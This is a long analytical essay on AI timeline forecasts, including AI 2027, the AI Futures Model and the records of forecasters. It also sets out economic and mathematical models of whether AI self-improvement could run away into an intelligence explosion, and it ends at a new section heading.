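On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model*, which predicts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone. At that point, a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

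The new model was more careful, but it still relied heavily on the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it and notes that one of them, which controls how the doubling time changes, could alone move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters.

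By August 2026 the AI Futures Project agreed that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting the date. Nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The team now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simple version assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

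Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed for an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey, and starting from that value brings the date forward to September 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, delays it to the spring of 2030.

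This method depends less on curvature, but one reader found a gap in it. An engineer who works 20 times as fast with AI may still be indispensable, because the AI may produce nothing without the engineer. The forecast needs evidence that AI can work alone, and measurements of how much it helps an engineer are not evidence of that.

A third method used the revenue of AI companies, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. The team acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his inputs.

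### The dates in late 2026

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and have moved earlier since. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder more than a year earlier.

| Forecast made | What it predicts | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, in the scenario | March 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
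| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, whole team | Probably during 2027 |

The last two rows concern a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. Their main reason is METR's November study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

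They take METR's study to mean that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November at under 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. If that reading is correct, the better-built model failed its first serious test, and the scenario that titotal criticized was closer to what happened. titotal had shown that the old model was a poor basis for its dates, not that the dates were too early.

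Other people who follow the same evidence are less sure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster research at an AI company is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that this automation is coming, but think a lack of data from fields outside AI research will then hold back progress, a question METR did not study.

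The team's central dates have moved by a year or more at least twice within twelve months. Forecasters are right to change their dates when new evidence arrives, but swings this large are a reason for caution. Someone who read only the latest update would probably underestimate how far the next one could move the dates.

### How the scenario compares with events

The team also grades the scenario against events by giving each numerical prediction a "pace". A pace of 1 means events are on the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of roughly 0.65 for 2025. By August 2026 the team's figure was 0.7 to 0.9.

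The details are more informative than the average:

| Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| Leading company has annual revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025 | OpenAI had about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that by October 2025 |
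| Leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was two months at most |
| Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026 | The team found no sign of this |

AI 2027's section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", and the team reasonably counts it as a success. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although they suspect the survey they chose measured this poorly.

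The grade for time horizons depends on which predicted curve the grader uses. Actual horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the original model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a chart that the team had circulated. The team says the chart contained an error, so the higher figure is the better test of the model, but readers in 2025 saw the curve on the chart.

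In the first grading, AI 2027 scored lowest on AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which an intelligence explosion depends on. The score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. The scenario had therefore started from a speedup that AI had not yet reached.

The pace also gives a forecast. The scenario allows about 21 months from publication to full automation of coding. At 75% of that speed, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. But this assumes that one pace applies to the whole scenario, and how fast revenue grows is not necessarily connected to how fast AI learns to do research.

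### Failed predictions on both sides

Critics of dated forecasts of human-level AI usually point to the record of earlier ones. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions going back to the 1950s and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. If forecasters keep predicting the same wait as the decades pass, they are probably not learning much about when human-level AI will arrive. A forecast of twenty years is also convenient for the forecaster, because it is near enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will check it.

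Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, a claim people still repeat. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the spreadsheet column they had taken to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, though the clustering did not depend on that column.

*AI 2027* departs from the pattern of earlier forecasts because it predicts superintelligence in under three years and lists intermediate steps that people can check. The record of those forecasts is still a reason to start out sceptical, but sceptical forecasters now have a poor record of their own in predicting AI's abilities.

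In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for specialists in subjects including AI and for superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well at predicting events such as elections and wars. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score.

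An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in every 43 cases, so one miss proves little. In a 2025 review, the institute looked at the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks. On average, the superforecasters had assigned the actual results a 9.7% probability, and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress, but the four questions are closely related, so they amount to fewer than four independent failures.

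The institute now runs a regular panel called LEAP, and its forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Todd (2026), who sits on the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most members expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. The best score was 94% by September.

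AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. By November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude had proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

Company leaders, who are often accused of hype, did better than any of these groups in Todd's comparison. They were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers could have corrected for this by assuming that anything promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

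Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey run by the website AI Digest. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Most forecasters in Todd's review correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The worst underestimates were of AI's capabilities, especially in mathematics, while most forecasters judged its effect on the wider economy much better.

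Many of these errors may come from a habit of discounting bold claims about AI. Cautious forecasters learned it because discounting such claims was usually right for decades, but it made them slow to notice when progress sped up. Todd admits to a version of this. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

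People take *AI 2027* seriously partly because of "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he described the following five years one by one. He correctly predicted that models would improve by writing out their reasoning in steps, that companies would spend more computing power on each answer, that the United States would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, and that a single training run would cost $100 million.

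In the essay, Kokotajlo also expected AI propaganda to help divide the internet into hostile ideological camps by 2026. That has not happened on anything like the scale he described. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI's future, notes that a member of the *AI 2027* team has acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared". Kokotajlo was unusually good at predicting the technology but, like other successful forecasters, less good at predicting how society would respond to it.

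Selection makes the essay's record look stronger than it is, because people tend to forget failed forecasts. Suppose 500 people had each published four bold guesses about AI in 2021, and each guess had an independent one-in-five chance of coming true. On average, 0.8 of them would get all four right by luck alone, and most of the others would be forgotten. Kokotajlo's guesses were not independent, and he gave reasons for them, so luck is unlikely to explain all of his success, but nobody knows how many similar essays failed.

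*AI 2027* is a better test of his judgement, because readers chose to track it before they knew the outcome. A pace of 0.7 to 0.9 is impressive for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction. In Todd's comparison, it is one of the most accurate forecasts.

### What nobody has been able to score

Most of those successes come from the part of the story that was easier to predict. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative than the 2021 essay. The essay described fairly ordinary growth in AI's abilities. *AI 2027* does the same for about two years, then has AI take over the research. People have so far graded only its predictions for those first two years.

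Other scorecards also leave some predictions ungraded. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. It marks the prediction of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 as "Pending". *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an independent project that follows the scenario prediction by prediction, has a category for claims "Not Yet Testable".

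A forecaster's record on short-range questions is some evidence of how well that person understands AI. It helps most with the first of the three claims that Dan Williams distinguishes, that AI will soon do most of the work of AI research, because forecasters already have scores on the trends this claim extends. It helps much less with the claim that research will then run away, because nobody has yet been able to check a prediction of runaway machine intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how much danger they expected from AI in the long run, so the best forecasters' scores cannot settle the dispute.

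Evidence from inside AI companies could help more than any forecaster's record, because it bears directly on whether AI's help speeds up the next improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls METR's November findings strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

The forecast for 2027 may also be impossible to score clearly. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. Its members also want AI companies to pause or slow down. If the companies do and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the team can say the condition was not met, and critics will not be able to tell whether the forecast would have failed anyway.

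## Models of whether self-improvement would run away

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI would run away. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth that forecasters expect after that, which would have to continue until machines were far beyond people. Some forecasters set the target at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. If intelligence doubled every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore need faster than exponential growth.

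### Thorstad's reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

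Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law, which took about 18 times as much research effort to sustain in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that AI systems doing research would run into the same problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

The chip figures weaken the forecasters' case less than they seem to. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. The industry had to keep hiring because faster chips did not produce more chip designers. If AI systems did the designing and ran on the chips, each doubling would supply about twice as much research labour, while the next doubling would need only about 14% more. This leaves out the factories, which cost billions of dollars and take years to build. But, as in Kremer's population model, a runaway can still happen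 when ideas get steadily harder to find, if the supply of researchers grows fast enough.

Factories come under two of Thorstad's other headings, bottlenecks and physical limits. Somebody has to mine the materials, build the plants and generate the power, and he thinks it implausible that all of these activities could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software has bottlenecks too, since the slowest part of an algorithm limits how fast the whole can run. When he wrote, transistors were already about ten atoms across, and packing them more tightly makes chips overheat.

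Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Researchers found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

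This argument depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) to show that the same progress can look linear or exponential. Thorstad had invited his opponents to name a measure that showed consistent exponential gains. METR's time horizons, published about a year after a journal accepted his paper, are one candidate, though critics doubt that hours are an even scale.

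### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that the ability to design intelligent systems rises in step with intelligence. To support it, he pointed out that Alan Turing helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. A fairly small difference in ability seemed to make an enormous difference to the result.

Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the relationship holds through many generations of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so general intelligence is different from the ability to design machines. Turing's computers also designed nothing. The reply succeeds against the example, but it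 doesn't show that returns diminish fast enough to prevent an explosion.

Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that the speed at which an AI improves equals the design effort that goes into it divided by how hard it is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance. In one of his models, an AI's intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

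Bostrom gets that result by assuming that an AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He supports this by supposing that AI's capacity had been doubling about every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and better software, while design effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad objects that effort did not stay constant, since the chip industry needed 18 times as much, and that intelligence did not double whenever hardware did. With those corrections, history suggests that improvement gets harder, and Bostrom's model no longer produces even exponential growth.

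Bostrom also listed ways improvement might be easy, such as giving an AI more to read or running it on more computers. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think they would help for long enough. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight might suddenly produce superintelligence, which is possible, but he gives no evidence for it.

Thorstad is right that neither philosopher justified sustained runaway growth. His own argument has a similar gap. He shows that several things slow progress, but he doesn't compare their combined strength with the strength of the feedback from better AI, a comparison that requires an equation.

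### The growth equation

Most recent models start from the assumption that an AI's capability, *A*, grows at a rate that depends on its present level:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the pace, and *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate, so percentage growth falls over time. If *r* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The table gives results for *k* = 1 and a starting capability of 1.

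| Year | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |
| Formula for year *t* | (1 + 0.2*t*)^5 | e^*t* | 1 / (1 − 0.2*t*)^5 |

After one year, the three cases are hard to tell apart. After five years, one has reached 32 and another infinity, so a modest error in *r* can completely change the forecast.

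Ord derives *r* from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, technology *A* improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.7, they make only about 1.6 times as much, because some of them repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.
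- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time technology doubles, the percentage growth that a fixed team can achieve falls to 71% of what it was.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down. But suppose that AI does the research and *A* is the efficiency of AI software. A company with computing power *C* can then run *C* × *A* AI researchers, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

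d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the first equation again, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. With λ at 0.7, *r* is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 0.9. These two cases are the outer columns of the table.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote about a software-driven explosion in 2025, define *r* differently from Ord, as the ratio λ / β. This is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the values differ. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, their *r* is 1.4 and Ord's is 1.2.

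Ord points out that this model does not really describe an intelligence explosion. As *A* grows, the company gets more AI researchers, but they don't have to be more intelligent. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI researchers to make their successors more intelligent.

The model may also overstate the chance of a runaway, because AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Suppose that thinking and experiments count equally, and that the company cannot get more computing power for experiments. Doubling the AI researchers then raises total research effort by only 41%, which cuts the effective λ from 0.7 to 0.35. With β at 0.5, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.85 and the model no longer predicts a runaway. A forecaster can reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. That helps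 only if researchers can keep learning from small experiments as their largest models grow.

### When several kinds of research help one another

AI might improve other things besides software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes the others more productive. In this model, growth can become explosive even if no field could produce explosive growth alone.

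Two fields that would each slow down alone can speed up without limit together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI software makes software improve 0.8% faster and hardware 0.4% faster, while a 1% improvement in hardware makes hardware improve 0.7% faster and software 0.3% faster. Software alone would slow down because 0.8 is less than 1, and hardware alone would slow down because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both get 1% better, software improves 1.1% faster (0.8 + 0.3) and so does hardware (0.4 + 0.7). This combined figure is above 1, so the two together speed up without limit. Finding the combined figure for a larger network of fields takes more algebra, but the threshold is still 1.

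Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

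The six-year figure is not a forecast, because the simulation assumes that AI can already do all of the software research, which is one of the main things forecasters and critics disagree about. It also assumes that the relationships behind recent progress would hold under conditions nobody has observed. The result that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion depends on AI taking over the remaining tasks fast enough.

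In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much progress an explosion would bring if an AI could do all AI research. They give a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of progress at the recent pace into one year. Their estimate depends on the initial speed-up, how quickly returns diminish, and how close software already is to its physical limits. Even that much progress would be finite, and a slowdown could follow.

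### Growth that outruns an exponential but never reaches infinity

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain in capability immediately speeding up the next. Ord objects that a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build its successor. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

A microphone near a loudspeaker works in a similar way. Sound from the speaker reaches the microphone and comes out again louder. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. Those gaps are short enough to ignore, but training an AI model can take months.

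Whether capability grows continuously or in steps makes a large difference to the mathematics. If capability *A* grows continuously according to d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with time measured in years, and starts at 1, it reaches infinity after one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds *A*² all at once, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This growth is far faster than exponential, but capability remains finite at every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period.

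Ord proves that a true infinity requires generation times that shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and improvements that add up without limit. Times that halve with each generation, like the intervals in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, shrink fast enough, but times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. If the times do shrink fast enough, the improvements don't need to get bigger, and one unit per generation would be enough.

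He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but that would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. Better ways of training a model take months to develop, and a new technology for making chips takes decades.

Shrinking doubling times, which *AI 2027* extrapolated, can also mislead an observer. If each generation brings a much bigger improvement than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero even though every generation takes just as long. Similarly, an AI that improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would grow faster than exponentially. If the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times as capable after a year, but its capability would never become infinite.

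The difference between infinite growth and very fast growth may not matter much for safety. Suppose the first generation takes six months, each later one takes 20% less time, and each doubles the AI's capability. Without a minimum generation time, capability becomes infinite after 30 months. If no generation can take less than a month, capability after 30 months is 8,192 times its starting level and still growing 4,096-fold a year. Ord says his result does not make self-improvement safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

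Ord expects that an intelligence explosion, if there is one, would start at the present exponential rate of growth and speed up as AI shortened the time between its own generations. Once that time could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as capability approached some ceiling. Critics who reject the singularity because nothing can grow to infinity are right about that limit, but it does not rule out a period of much faster growth.

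### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI models have become central to building new ones, but predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. He says a runaway requires a closed loop in which models can keep improving themselves, bigger gains from each new model, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions.

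One source of friction is that AI can most easily automate research that optimises a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. Lambert says that a model with a better score is often no more useful to its users. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together and improve one ability without damaging others. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of AI models, but says it never changed how he worked.

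Another argument is that each extra AI worker adds less than the last. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four AI agents, and some people can direct thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same trouble soon. Copies of one model also tend to think of the same solutions.

He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about splitting work among processors. If only 95% of a job can be divided up, ten workers finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 16.8 times as fast, and no number can finish it more than 20 times as fast. In the growth equation, this corresponds to a λ that falls towards zero as the number of AI researchers rises.

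The remaining friction comes from money and company politics. People decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Lambert doubts that they will hand those decisions to AI. He describes this as a fairly small obstacle, but one that better models will not remove.

Lambert wrote in March 2026 and based his points about agents mainly on his experience with the models of that time. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, drew the opposite conclusion from AI's success at verifiable tasks. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to make so much progress in a single year that by 2030 it at least equals the best experts in every field. The two disagree about how much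 of AI research is verifiable and how much depends on judgement and on balancing many goals.

### How strong the loop is now

Nine economists tried to put numbers on the loop in a paper they released in July 2026 and revised in September. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

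- **The return to research.** This is how much more efficient AI software becomes, in the long run, for each 1% of extra research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- **The response of AI models to better software.** They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and set this at 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
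- **The response of research to better AI models.** This is how much one extra ECI point adds to research effort.

The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third has to be at least 1 / 6.5, which means a one-point gain must make research at least about 15% more productive to produce the next point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop's strength is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. One point gained from outside the loop leads to another 0.6 of a point, then a third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points, so the loop amplifies progress but cannot sustain it. They add that the 9% seems to be rising.

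The paper lists several estimates of the yearly growth in software efficiency, and the choice among them is enough to change the answer. The table uses the authors' assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop if the actual gain is 9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
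| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 times (initial training, the estimate used) | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times (whole development process) | 1.1 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10 times (whole development process) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate, the loop already sustains itself. With the lowest, it would have to be more than four times as strong.

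The figure of 9% is at least as uncertain. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported about four times. If AI models gained ten ECI points over the same period, the productivity gain per point would be 3% for a factor of 1.4, 7% for a factor of 2 and 15% for a factor of 4. The last figure would put the loop right at the threshold. But people may misjudge how much AI helps them, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast does not make the whole company's research four times as productive.

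### Naam's gap of five to ten times

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than that. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His model comes from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all eight coauthors belong.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to estimate how much better AI adds to research effort, using spending instead of engineers' opinions. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI models shows how much their work contributes. Older estimates suggest that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. If running AI takes up 10% of the research budget, one point then adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Self-improvement needs about 15% per point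 to run away, so the loop would be five to ten times too weak.

By this method, even with the more favourable estimate of 30%, the loop could sustain itself only if at least half of all research spending went on running AI models. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, and it may be changing quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been at most 1% at the start and could have been up to 100% by the end. The estimates of what an extra point is worth are old and combine studies of different tasks and models.

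Naam has other reasons to doubt that self-improvement would run away. He argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep progress at the same pace, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. On this view, AI can do more and more of the research without speeding up progress, because its help only offsets the growing difficulty. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in company data like those he used to challenge METR's time horizons.

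METR's November study of Anthropic has since challenged that last point, because it found that progress there had sped up. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that if overall progress has doubled in speed, AI must have sped up the research work by far more than a factor of two. This is because AI's help with research does not directly give a company more chips or data, and research itself has steep diminishing returns.

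That inference is sound, but it also supports Naam's argument. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much research effort, and doubling it again takes sixteen times the original effort. The more research effort the acceleration at Anthropic took, the less each further unit of effort adds to the pace, and the harder it is for the loop to sustain itself.

Naam says he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the article, is agnostic. He thinks the case necessarily rests on many assumptions. He also thinks the answer may not matter much in practice, because he expects that AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects even without a runaway.

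### Accelerations that stop or stay narrow

An acceleration can also sustain itself for a while and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing to zero, the total only halves. Gains are also limited when a technique is close to its maximum efficiency. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical efficiency, AI cannot make it more than twice as efficient, however intelligent it is.

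The acceleration might also be confined to what AI researchers need. In one version of their model, AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms while its ability to do other valuable work grows no faster than before. Better optimisation alone can keep the loop going. AI would then become extremely good at making itself more efficient, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, but would not transform medicine or management. Some progress might spill over into work that is harder to check, but the model does not quantify this.

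These possibilities weaken the step from a strong loop to superintelligence but do not rule it out. Two of the authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR. In a July note for METR, they wrote that none of the evidence for such obstacles was overwhelming and that they could not exclude "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They called their numerical estimates "very loose" and said the most uncertain link was the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

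The paper's finding that the loop is too weak today is consistent with the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth explodes within six years. Basil Halperin is an author of both. The paper covers AI that still works alongside people, while the simulation shows what might follow if AI took over all software research. Critics and forecasters can each cite the result that supports their view, but they disagree mostly about how the strength of the loop will change as AI takes over more of the work.

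### What would have to be measured

The main sources concentrate on different parts of the loop, and none of those parts is well measured.

| Source | What it disputes | Its position | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorstad | How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | Too fast for a sustained runaway | Good for chips and drugs, weak for AI software |
| Davidson and colleagues | The combined strength of several loops | Above 1 with enough automation | A simulation of conditions that do not yet exist |
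| Ord | The shortest possible generation time | Above zero, so no true infinity | A proof, but no measured minimum |
| Lambert | What each extra AI agent adds (λ) | Less and less | Mostly researchers' experience |
| Cunningham and colleagues | How much better AI adds to research | About 9% per ECI point, with 15% needed | Workers' own estimates |
| Naam | The strength of the loop as a whole | Five to ten times too weak | Incomplete data from a few companies |

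Past data provide only limited evidence about λ and β. Jones designed his model for a whole economy, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. AI researchers are applying it to companies whose staff and computing power have doubled or tripled annually. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence that returns to AI software research are high enough for a runaway, but calls that evidence highly uncertain.

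Ord adds that even better data could not establish whether or when a curve reaches infinity, because that depends on the curve's whole future and any measurement covers only a limited range of capability. Measuring an *r* of 1.2 today would be evidence for a runaway, but *r* could fall below 1 next year. An *r* of 0.8 could also rise as AI took over more of the work. He suggests also tracking how *r* changes and how far the generation time can fall, and he thinks governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

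Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest that a company give its research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, which would provide the best evidence about λ and the need for computing power. This experiment would be expensive, though using AI agents in place of people would reduce the cost. The cheapest alternative is to ask research managers in a survey how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

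## The measurement of AI speeding up research at Anthropic

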